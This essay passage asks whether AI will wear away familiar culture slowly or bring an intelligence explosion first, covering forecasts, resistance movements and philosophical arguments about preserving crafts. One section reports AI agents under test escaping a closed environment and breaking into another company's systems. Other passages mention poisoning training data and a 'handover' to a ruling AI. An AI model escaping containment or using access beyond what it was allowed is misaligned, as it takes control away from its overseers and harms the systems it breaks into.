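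The doubling time is also uncertain. In METR's January 2026 table, it was 89 days for the period since 2024, which means growth of about 17 times a year instead of 8. A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. If a job required five tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, AI would complete it only about 3% of the time.

A straight line is just as doubtful a projection for the firms' use of AI. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) finds that it fits the early part of an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up after a tipping point and levels off when few firms are left to adopt it. Three simple curves pass through the same two figures but give very different dates.

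| Curve through 18% and 22% | What stays constant | Time from 22% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Percentage points added each month | 9.7 years |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% | Growth in the ratio of users to non-users | 7.1 years |
| Exponential | Percentage growth in the number of users | 4.3 years |

Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and a recession or a serious accident could change any of them. Even the correct curve would reveal little about how much people use AI. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts emails with AI, and its customs may not have changed at all.

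### A dramatic event in an ordinary month

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Minneapolis figures suggest that most American firms were not yet using AI at the time. Shops, schools and hospitals were running much as before. Accounts of gradual loss tend to assume the opposite order, in which dramatic events come only after years of quiet change.

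The incident is good evidence that something alarming can happen long before AI has changed most of a culture, but it does little to show that an intelligence explosion would come first. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who points out that the agents were still pursuing a task people had given them. They hadn't set their own goals or learned to sustain themselves, and OpenAI could shut them down.

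The event even fits the view that AI is a normal technology, since breaking into a computer doesn't require firms to reorganise or customers to change their habits. But it weakens the case for any simple sequence of automation, then cultural loss, then danger. Dangerous abilities can spread faster than useful ones, and an accident could happen at any stage.

### Forecasts and what they imply for culture

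Expert forecasts differ by decades, partly because experts define the event differently. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by the two camps in late 2025, defines strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid self-improvement, gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than that person's April 2025 estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

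Larger groups fall between these positions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 from experts and 2047 from people with strong forecasting records, assuming AGI arrives this century. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 53% gave at least even odds to a feedback loop that made technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. That survey is now old, and it asked about a feedback loop rather than AGI.

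None of these forecasts includes a date for the loss of familiar culture, but we can still work out how fast that culture would have to change to disappear before an intelligence explosion. Suppose that from 2026 a constant share of the surviving practices vanished each year, and that an intelligence explosion began as soon as strong AGI arrived.

| Strong AGI arrives in | Practices already gone at 1% a year | At 2% a year | At 5% a year |
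|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4% | 8% | 19% |
| 2035 | 9% | 17% | 37% |
| 2050 | 21% | 38% | 71% |

Most of the culture would disappear before the explosion only if AGI came late and practices changed quickly. People would have to give up about 7.4% of the remaining practices every year for half to be gone by 2035, or almost 16% a year for half to be gone by 2030. An early explosion would therefore come partway through the loss, though people in the trades that changed first might already have lost most of the culture they knew.

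### What would separate the three orderings

Higher test scores give little reason to prefer one camp over the other, because both allowed for them. In Asterisk, both thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including the third version of ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports a top score of 62.7% on the standard setup, up from below 1% in March. The camps disagree about what happens when AI is applied to ordinary work.

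| What to watch | If the explosion comes first | If cultural change comes first | If both are slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of research in AI companies | Accelerates sharply while few outsiders use the results | May accelerate in software, but other skills wait for deployment | Rises, then runs into new obstacles |
| AI's first attempt at a job it has never practised | Usually succeeds | Usually fails, then improves quickly with use | Usually fails, then improves over many years |
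| Share of working hours that involve AI | Low until the acceleration | Rises quickly beforehand | Rises slowly |
| Practices that people of a given age can carry out | Mostly survive until the acceleration | Decline rapidly beforehand | Decline slowly |

Small tests could help too. A comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says that Narayanan would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight away in 2025 or 2026. But people would have to agree beforehand how often it could fail and still count as working. Both camps in Asterisk thought that AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029, even if it did well on a benchmark version of the task.

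Researchers could test Reed's argument more directly by training one version of a model on records from working heating firms and another only on manuals and simulations, then trying both at firms that neither had seen. If the second version did just as well, laboratories would not need to wait for the rest of the economy. If it failed repeatedly while the first kept improving, AI would probably have to be used in many workplaces before it could surpass the people in them.

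## Whether people would resist

If AI has to spend years in heating firms before it can do a repairer's job, repairers will have years in which to object. The argument for a slow loss of familiar culture depends on there being little resistance, either because people adapt to each small change or because they dislike the changes but fail to act together.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this hard to believe. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticises two accounts of gradual harm from AI, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University. He says both include feedback that makes the drift worse but none that checks it, so they show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He blames this omission on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society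 follows. He prefers an image from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent machine abruptly brings down civilisation. In an accumulative one, ordinary harms from many AI systems build up and weaken institutions until a fairly small shock causes an irreversible collapse.

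She illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040. She calls it MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals steal identities through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

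This story ends in a sudden collapse that threatens the survival of civilisation, so it isn't about the loss of familiar culture. But it depends on the assumption Jedlička criticises, because the harms accumulate for more than a decade and nobody manages to stop them.

But he overstates his case. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, though their governments respond with even more of it. In her scenario, a universal basic income falls short because companies resist the necessary taxes. Her diagram of rising risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries. A fairer complaint would be that whatever people do in her scenario either fails or makes things worse. She says researchers still need to find out when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Until they do, it's hard to say how likely the scenario is.

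### What could turn the drift

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, meaning that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, Jedlička argues, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. A town that lost its call centre through bad management might still vote for politicians who promise to restrict AI.

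Beliefs have more effect once people organise around them. Marx's analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a programme and their opponents something to organise against. Jedlička imagines a similar split between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He sees early signs of resistance in strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI models by planting bad training data. Many of the workers at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier victims of automation did, but the loyalists would have far more money.

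Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, an effect economists call lock-in. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Strict early rules on AI might last as well. But lock-in preserves whatever comes first, so if schools came to rely on AI tutors before anyone wrote the rules, the tutors would be hard to remove.

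Countries are also likely to take different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections could soften the effects of job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy lets it restrict AI in ways the American government has mostly avoided. So a cultural practice that died out in one country might survive in another, and people could relearn it from there.

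Attachment to machines could weaken resistance to automation, while reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems to be under threat, could strengthen it. People can become attached to machines, as children did within days in one study of home robots, and might then defend them politically. But a customer who can no longer reach a human repairer might demand one, even if he usually chose the machine when both were available.

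These mechanisms make a steady loss of culture less likely, but they don't show that people would keep their culture. Attachment and lock-in could just as easily speed up its loss. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong any of the mechanisms are, and he says his framework is not a complete predictive model.

### The social singularity

Jedlička's "social singularity" is a break in social life that could result from people expecting human-level AI or an intelligence explosion. Their response must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and delays alone don't qualify. The break could come before the technology reaches any threshold.

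Predicting superhuman AI can therefore help prevent it. If enough people believe the prediction and fear the technology, they may pass laws or start a revolt that stops it from arriving. Jedlička also allows for worse outcomes, in which the warnings fail and the technology arrives anyway, or a government crushes the revolt and becomes more secure than before.

He thinks the timing would be very hard to predict, and cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds. Suppose there are 100 people in a square. One will riot without encouragement, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last person, who will join once 99 are. All 100 end up rioting. Now suppose the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one. The riot stops at a single person, although the two crowds are so similar that an opinion poll would hardly show a difference.

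A prediction can fulfil itself, as when teenagers avoid a trade because they expect robots to take it over. Each teenager can make that choice alone, but repairers, customers or voters who wanted to keep the trade alive would have to agree on a rule and enforce it. Expecting a practice to disappear therefore tends to hasten its end, unless people already have a union, party or other organisation through which to defend it.

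The idea is also hard to test, because Jedlička says events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest began "out of the blue". A few quiet years would then be no evidence against it, just as a few years of normal employment are no evidence against Chace's avalanche.

Even a successful revolt against automation might not preserve a familiar culture. Within a few years, the French revolutionaries changed the calendar, weights and measures, and how people addressed one another. A society divided between AI loyalists and anti-AI radicals could become as strange to its older members as one that had automated everything without resistance.

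### Whether resistance would hold

Kulveit and colleagues addressed Jedlička's point before he made it, in a January 2025 paper. They doubt that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, because pressures in the economy, culture and the state each weaken the defences of the other two.

Suppose repairers campaigned for a law requiring a person to approve every boiler repair. Companies that profited from AI could lobby against it and advertise cheaper repairs. Customers used to machines might not care much. A government that collected more tax from AI companies than from workers would have less reason to listen to the repairers. The repairers might be able to overcome any one of these obstacles by itself.

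Protecting one system can also make another more vulnerable. If the state protected culture by regulating what AI could say, it would gain power over what its citizens heard. If voters gained more direct power over the state, a harmful movement that spread with the help of AI could do more damage through voting.

Competition between countries is their best answer to Jedlička's point about different paths. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI might keep its people's influence at home but lose power abroad. The strongest economies could then be the ones whose people had the least influence. Limits on AI would also become harder to enforce as the cost of obeying them rose.

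This reply is good for a late stage, when governments and employers no longer need most people, but much weaker for the present. Workers can still strike, governments still depend on their taxes, and police officers and soldiers can still refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and shut down unrest, but they give no strong reason to think it could do this before people revolted.

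The two papers may therefore both be right, but about different periods. People have the most power to resist early on, while others still need them, but the losses at that stage are small and scattered, so few people have a strong reason to resist.

### What the machine-breakers achieved

Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–12, as evidence that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance. He describes them as protesting against power looms, which is only partly true. The movement began among stocking-knitters in the Midlands and spread to cloth-finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire.

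Some employers raised pay for a while, but Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death and the government sent in thousands of troops. Manufacturers kept installing machines, and within about twenty years power looms wove more than half of Britain's cotton cloth.

The knitters had worked at knitting frames for generations and weren't opposed to machines as such. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings and hired people who hadn't served an apprenticeship. To that extent they were defending a culture as well as their pay. They lost that fight too, and in 1814 Parliament repealed the old law that required apprenticeships.

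The Swing rioters did better. From 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. The courts hanged some of them and transported hundreds to Australia. Yet Hobsbawm and fellow historian George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. One likely reason is that labour was so cheap that the machines saved farmers little. Today's limits on AI might last in jobs where it is only slightly cheaper than a person, but they would be under much more pressure where it did the work for a tenth of the price.

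Jedlička's modern example is the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how film and television studios could use AI. The writers had a union and the studios still needed them, whereas few boiler apprentices or carers could stop an industry by refusing to work.

### The Texas data-centre pause

Resistance to AI in 2026 went furthest where its physical presence was hard to ignore. Texas had the country's fastest-growing market for data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on connecting new data centres to the electricity grid until regulators had completed an audit. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), large users were asking for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record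 demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres.

Not everyone took the order seriously as a form of resistance. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics even as Gov. Abbott, industry leaders tout it* that industry leaders had welcomed the audit and that policy experts doubted it would do much to slow growth. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Campaigners discovered in October that some permits were still getting through. The agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. On 3 November Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Governors lose for many reasons, so the result doesn't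 show how much voters cared about data centres.

Less than two weeks later, Abbott's office told the agency that grid officials had finished gathering information about the effects on communities, and permits resumed by 16 November. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* says that one went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. It also says the audit was complete, which appears to be wrong. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* says that the full findings weren't due until 10 December, and that there was no public sign by 28 November that the separate pause on grid connections had ended. A company with a permit could therefore start building but might still have no electricity.

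The outcome was still open in early December. Hinojosa was due to take office in January, and legislators had filed several bills to restrict data centres. The grid operator had asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers about energy, water and noise. By 3 December only six had shown any willingness, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

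The episode partly supports Jedlička, because opposition grew in both parties within a year and changed what a governor who had welcomed the industry would approve. But it also supports Kulveit and colleagues, because one of the two pauses lasted only eight weeks. It is unclear how much AI development the pauses delayed. Many of the requests were speculative, and in September the grid operator excluded 373 projects from its first planning study. Companies can also build in other states.

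### Protecting a job and protecting a culture

Very little of the opposition in Texas was about culture. Residents worried about electricity bills, drought, pollution, noise and light. Abbott's letter mentioned "championing Texas values", but he asked for information about money, ownership, power, water and nuisance to neighbours. A data centre that recycled its water and generated its own electricity could meet most of these objections and still run the AI that replaced an apprentice's older colleague.

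Other resistance had different aims, and some of it would protect familiar practices more directly.

| Resistance | What it mainly protects | What it could do for familiar culture |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Pay, standards of work and apprenticeship | Keep a trade's customs, if it had succeeded |
| Swing rioters | Winter work | Keep threshing by hand for some years |
| Hollywood writers | Pay and credit | Keep people writing scripts |
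| Texas pause | Electricity, water and quiet | Slow change down, if companies don't build elsewhere |
| California's ban on firing decisions by AI alone | Workers facing dismissal | Keep a person involved in one decision |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | People who use AI for company | Leave more room for human relationships |

California's ban protects against unfair treatment but wouldn't prevent automation. An employer could still replace every repairer with a machine, as long as a person made the decision. China's rules, under which companies withdrew some human-like agents, come closer to protecting a culture because they affect whom people turn to for company. But taking away a lonely person's chatbot doesn't provide human company. The rules also give the state more say over private life, the kind of side effect Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

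Resistance can help a culture even when that isn't its purpose. The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was about the speed of AI development rather than any particular custom, but the slower development its signatories wanted would give people more time to learn practices and pass them on.

People can also defend a culture without laws or strikes. Listeners can filter out AI music, and many speakers seem to have dropped "delve" once it became known as a chatbot's word. Such choices work best when one person can make them alone. An apprentice who would rather learn from an older colleague can do so only if the firm still employs experienced repairers and gives them time to teach. To keep that option, apprentices would have to organise before the last of them retired, when most apprentices might still find the machine more convenient.

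## Whether losing a familiar culture would be bad

Repairers who organised to save their trade would have to explain why it was worth saving. If machines kept houses warmer for less money, customers might reasonably ask what anyone had lost apart from some jobs, though that question is harder for a craft that people love.

Imagine a town with forty violin makers, whose craft has passed from master to apprentice for 300 years. Over three decades, AI-run workshops develop violins that good players prefer in blind tests and that cost a tenth as much. Far more children learn on a decent instrument. The makers receive generous pensions, so none of them falls into poverty as the handloom weavers did. But no young person takes up the trade, and eventually the last maker dies.

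### Cohen's bias towards what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011), a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, defends one kind of conservatism, a bias towards keeping what has value even when something more valuable could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for how much value it has. They can also value it because of its relation to them, as parents value their own children. Cohen adds more briefly that people have to accept some things as given.

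One of Cohen's examples is a fine statue that someone destroys to make a slightly better one. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes his complaint that a person who happily does this treats the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". If we care about the statue itself, we have a reason to regret losing it even when the world contains more beauty afterwards.

On this view, the town could be right to accept the machines for their better violins and still have reason to regret losing the makers' craft. But Cohen's bias applies only to things that already exist, so he would have no complaint about the missing craft if machines had built the town's violins from the start.

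Cohen didn't say how strong the bias should be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him asking readers not to expect him to weigh it against other considerations. The town therefore can't use his argument to work out how many children with good violins would justify the loss of one tradition.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge actions only by how good the results are, can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as a value. Suppose the makers' craft scores 10 for its violins and 3 for its history, and the machines score 12 for their violins. A consequentialist would keep the craft, since its total is 13. If the machines scored 14, a consequentialist would let the craft go, while Cohen could still want to keep it. Counting everything that matters about the old practice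 therefore removes only part of the disagreement. Sass accepts that people may have stronger reason to preserve historic things than to promote their value.

Jacob Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but he doubts that this always gives us a reason to preserve them. Nobody has to keep a sandcastle or a pavement drawing for ever, for example. Cohen's principle also has trouble with restoration. Nebel imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen wanted to protect, becomes a Christian rock label and could then change back. Because the principle favours whatever exists, it would give some support to keeping the record label.

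Nebel proposes that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, preservation is good for it. Cutting off a conversation before it achieves its aim is bad for it, but continuing it once the aim is achieved may do it no good. A craft seems more like a conversation than a statue, because each generation of makers responds to the one before. The end of an instrument-making tradition, for example, would be worse if its makers still had new ideas about sound than if they had been copying the same model for a century.

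Nebel's proposal also excludes practices that don't deserve preservation. Nobody would be obliged to preserve a tradition of beating apprentices, for example, even if it were as old as the craft.

### Attachment and tradition

Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, bases the case for preservation on people's attachments. As Nebel explains his view, valuing something means seeing reasons to respond to it in certain ways, including cherishing and preserving it. If the thing is worth valuing, those reasons are real. People can become attached only to things they are acquainted with, so they can't value a replacement that doesn't exist yet, however good it may turn out to be.

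This fits traditions well. A violin maker values the workshop where she learned and the teacher whose habits she still has more than craftsmanship in general. She may also want to pass on what she received. Better violins in thirty years would not give her another workshop to love in the meantime.

But Nebel points out that as people grow attached to the replacement and stop caring about the original, their reasons to restore the original can fade too. The end of the craft is a serious loss for the violin makers and the musicians who knew them, but their grandchildren, who love the machine-made violins, may have nothing to regret. The same would be true of a boiler repairer's granddaughter who never went to work with him.

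Nebel thinks this makes value depend too much on who happens to care, because there would still be a reason not to destroy a great work of art that everyone had forgotten. He also notes that people value parts of their heritage they never knew first-hand, which is hard to explain if acquaintance is required. For example, a violin maker's granddaughter might miss the craft even though she was born after it ended.

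### When an act stops being possible

In *Radical Hope*, Jonathan Lear (2006) discusses the example of the Crow, a people of the western United States who lived by hunting until the late nineteenth century, when the buffalo disappeared and they came under pressure to settle on a reservation. Lear starts from a remark by their chief Plenty Coups, who said that after the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and added, "After this nothing happened."

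A great deal did happen in the ordinary sense. Plenty Coups lived until 1932 and told his story at length a few years before his death, according to Critical Muslim. Lear takes the remark to mean that nothing could any longer count as an event in the old way of life. A Crow warrior had won honour by striking an armed enemy with a stick and getting away. After the US government outlawed fighting between tribes, a man could no longer perform that act, even if he swung the stick.

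Taylor (2007), in *A Different Kind of Courage*, stresses that he is not describing genocide, because many Crow survived although "their culture is gone". The quoted phrase is too strong, since Crow people still speak their language and hold ceremonies. But Taylor's point distinguishes the survival of people from the survival of the life they knew how to lead.

Lear's idea implies a worse loss for the violin town than Cohen's or Scheffler's does. A maker's daughter could still carve a violin, but only as a hobby. If being a great maker meant building the instruments that the best players relied on, she couldn't become one, however skilful she was, even though the old standard of success would still make sense to her.

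Jack Clark of Anthropic describes a milder case in a lecture he gave at Oxford in May (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). He used to make charts of AI progress by hand, which meant reading many papers and working out which measurements to trust. Academics at Stanford saw the charts as proof that he had done the reading, and he became a co-founder of their AI Index project. An AI system now makes such charts for him in minutes. He is delighted with it, but a chart is no longer much proof of a newcomer's diligence.

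Most people would survive the loss of one craft because they have other ways to succeed. The violin makers, for example, are also parents, neighbours and singers. For the Crow, hunting and war had shaped much of the rest of life, so losing them did wider damage. An AI system that took over one craft would not do comparable damage, but AI that made people unnecessary in most kinds of work at once might come closer.

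The Crow also lost their way of life under coercion, so it's hard to separate the effect of cultural loss from the effects of hunger, confinement and defeat. Cohen's argument would count against destroying that way of life even if the settlers' had been better by some measure. In *Placed*, Switzer (2023) brings Cohen's respect for existing value into decolonizing philosophy.

Lear thinks the Crow still had reason to hope. When Plenty Coups was nine, he had a dream that foretold the end of the buffalo, and it later helped his people find a new identity. Lear calls their hope "radical" because they had to trust that a good life was possible before they could say what it would be like. The violin makers' children could hope in the same way, provided they had a real part in making what came next.

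### The argument from constant change

People have long complained about their children's values. Every generation loses some of its parents' world, and hardly anyone thinks this makes history a disaster. Few people today would return to 1826 if they also had to accept its infant deaths, its slavery and its laws about women. The violin once replaced the viol, and the town's violin makers presumably don't worry about what happened to the viol makers. On this view, their own disappearance is sad for them but normal.

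Distress during a change is also a poor measure of harm. The technologist Mark Pesce expects the singularity to seem gradual to people living through it. *Peri-Singular* (Pesce 2026) cites reports, collected by John Allsopp, of programmers who feel loss and worthlessness as machines outperform them. Pesce takes their grief seriously and expects people in other professions to feel it too, but he thinks people will get through it.

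His evidence comes from the board game Go. After the program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, Lee retired, saying that his reason for playing had vanished. Other players studied with AI, and their game improved. The commentator Park Jeong-sang says that players have abandoned moves they once considered common sense and adopted techniques that didn't exist before. Kim Chae-young, one of the leading female players, says she needed time to give up what she had learned, because her intuitions had turned out to be wrong.

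The example of Go only partly supports Pesce's argument. Human Go players kept an audience after losing to a machine because people want to watch other people play. But most musicians want a good violin and don't need to watch anyone carve it. Pesce concludes that people are left with "everything else", but he also expects machines to do a growing list of jobs as well as people do, or better, and he doesn't explain what would remain.

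Shannon Vallor answers that the programmers are judging themselves by the wrong standard. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she objects to calling a machine "superhuman" for solving problems faster than people do. A ranking by task performance ignores that people feel, care for one another and understand their place in the world. This is a good reason for a redundant programmer not to feel worthless as a person. It is less help to a violin maker who misses being useful to musicians, because she can respect herself and still have no customers.

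The same point applies to pleasure in the work itself. In Internazionale's *Cosa ci toglie la tecnologia e come riprendercelo* (2026), the essayist Rebecca Solnit describes a gardener who calculated what his tomatoes would cost per kilo if he charged for his materials and time. He meant the figure to be absurd, because he enjoyed growing the tomatoes as well as eating them. Similarly, blind tests of violins don't measure what the makers got from making them. But anyone can still grow tomatoes at home, and the town could keep this part of the craft as a pastime.

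The claim that few people would go back is weaker than it looks, because people tend to prefer the culture that formed them. A villager from 1826 might be just as unwilling to stay in the present. A loss that happens to everyone can still be harmful, as the death of parents is. But both the argument and the history of the weavers show that people can build good lives after their parents' world has gone, provided they do most of the building themselves.

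### A culture that never changes

Some people who worry about AI fear instead that groups will use it to stop their culture from changing at all. Their example is a group of Christian homeschoolers who, in the year 3000, still meet every Wednesday and teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

The scenario assumes that many other things go well. Neither AI nor a small group of people seizes power, and everyone receives enough money to live on. But AI makes the outside world more frightening. It produces the addictive entertainment that Kulveit and colleagues expect, and it makes manipulating an ordinary person cheap enough to be worthwhile. Parents who want to keep their children away from these dangers have good reasons.

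AI also makes it easier for parents in a closed community to keep outside ideas from their children. Today, these parents have to check books, find like-minded families and write their own lessons, and their children may struggle later because they lack qualifications and contacts. An AI system could write thousands of exciting novels that fit the parents' beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sends. If nobody needed a job, this upbringing would not hurt the children economically. If medicine also stopped ageing, the elders who made the rules would no longer die of old age and be replaced.

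Optimists reply that people who thought carefully would eventually want their beliefs to follow the evidence. But many people care more about a belief at the centre of their identity than about a general principle of open-mindedness. If an AI system told a congregation that its faith was unfounded, the congregation might switch to another system.

The scenario depends on governments leaving such groups alone for a thousand years, which is a long time for any arrangement to last. Some children would surely find a way out, but even imperfect isolation could do harm. A child who never hears of evolution can't decide whether to reject it, and her parents may have picked every source she could use to question their decision.

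Both fears can come true, because fast change outside gives groups a reason to shut themselves in. Some people would lose the culture they knew, while others could no longer leave theirs. If a group replaced 5% of its practices each year, as in the earlier illustration, then after 30 years it would share only about a fifth of its old practices with neighbours who had stopped changing.

The fears can't both rest on the value of familiarity, though. If familiarity were all that mattered, the unchanging homeschoolers would have the best culture. Anyone disturbed by their future must care about something else too, such as truth or the freedom to leave. The scenario also preserves only one of the four things people can lose. The children would recognise every custom, but they would have little influence over the stories AI wrote for them or the rules it enforced. Similarly, a violin guild that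 had AI teach the methods of 2026 for ever would keep its customs but lose the arguments between makers that had shaped them.

### Change that people make together

Cultural change seems much less troubling when the people affected helped make it. In his Oxford lecture, Clark told his audience to "explore the future" instead of retreating from the present. He believes that people must choose and build a new world together, and that those who deny what AI can do will be left reacting to decisions made elsewhere.

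His own experience is appealing. After ten years of writing a newsletter by hand, he turned his methods into instructions for an AI system and asked for 20 more charts. It read a few hundred papers and produced some charts he had never thought of. He regards the result as an extension of himself. He still writes the newsletter because it keeps giving the system new material of his own to work from.

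But that depended on the ten years of experience. Someone who starts with the machine has none to put into it. Clark also had more choice than most people. Some of his colleagues at Anthropic no longer write code, and he says changes in the work have led people there to switch roles several times a year. They at least work for the company that is causing the change, while a violin maker elsewhere can only decide how to respond to it.

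Clark's choice between exploring and retreating also leaves out a reasonable third option. A town could accept that machines make better violins and still decide to keep some of its violin makers. Clark does allow for collective choices, including how to distribute the benefits of AI, and he says a coordinated worldwide slowdown would probably be good if it were possible.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo moved to San Francisco this autumn and found much less interest there in choosing the future together. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she reports that an employee of a leading AI company told her he could see no future except one in which a benevolent AI ruled everyone. This was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it better than extinction. The idea is usually called "handover". People would live in comfort but no longer decide civilisation's direction.

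Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also finds almost no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. Her complaint would hold even if everyone were healthy and the machines made wonderful music. *Being Against Handoverism*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes her as saying that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

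It is unclear how common this view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one observer's estimate rather than a survey result. Amodei has rejected the idea, though Williams doubts him. Mowshowitz thinks most companies have no better plan than a handover, even though they know people don't want one. He considers every alternative worse except not building superintelligent AI.

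The distinction between making a change and suffering it is less clear in ordinary life. Nobody voted for most past changes in language, manners or music, and few people feel wronged by them. Free choices in a market can also produce a result that nobody wanted. Suppose each of 1,000 players gains £500 by buying a machine-made violin but would give up £700 to keep the makers' craft alive. One purchase hardly affects the makers, so every player buys a machine-made violin, the craft dies, and each player ends up £200 worse off by their own valuation.

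The players could avoid this by agreeing to support the makers. But agreement doesn't guarantee fairness. If 10,000 residents voted to replace 40 makers, the town would have chosen the change together, but others would still have imposed it on the makers. A change can also turn out badly even though people chose it, or be good even though it was imposed, as when a law stops masters from beating their apprentices. Whether people had a say matters, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the new culture is better.

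Children have no say in whether the town adopts the machines or a closed community keeps the old rules, but they inherit the result. Adults can give them the ability to change course later, which requires some knowledge of the alternatives and enough influence to act on it.

### Where the verdicts differ

Small changes to the violin example show what each view depends on.

| View | Amateurs still make violins by hand | The whole town, makers included, agreed to the machines | Everyone who knew the makers has died |
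|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen: keep particular things of value | A smaller loss, since part of the craft survives | Still a loss, though perhaps one worth accepting | Still a loss, even if nobody feels it |
| Scheffler: keep what people rightly value | A small loss for those who mainly loved the making | Still a loss for anyone attached to the craft | Little left to regret, unless people value its memory |
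| Lear: some acts are no longer possible | Still a loss if mastery meant supplying great players | The same loss, though easier to prepare for | Over, if people have found new ways to excel |
| Constant change: every generation loses a world | No special harm | No special harm | No special harm |
| Teslo: people should direct their own future | Still objectionable if the amateurs had no say | Much less objectionable | Still objectionable if their descendants have no say |

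The views disagree most about the case in the last column, which is also how the slow loss of a culture would end. On Scheffler's account, the grandchildren have little reason to mourn, whereas on Cohen's, something valuable may have been lost whether they know it or not. No survey could decide between the two accounts, because both predict that the grandchildren would be content.

Before the last maker dies, the town could satisfy several of these views at once by buying cheap violins for its children and paying four makers to go on working and teaching. Paying each maker £50,000 a year would cost a town of 10,000 people £20 per resident annually. Cohen and Scheffler would have less to regret, and the children could later decide for themselves whether to continue the craft. This would not meet Lear's concern unless some musicians still wanted the makers' violins for serious use. If the town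 waited until all the makers had died, anyone who wanted to revive the craft would have to learn from old instruments and written instructions, without the teacher every earlier maker had.
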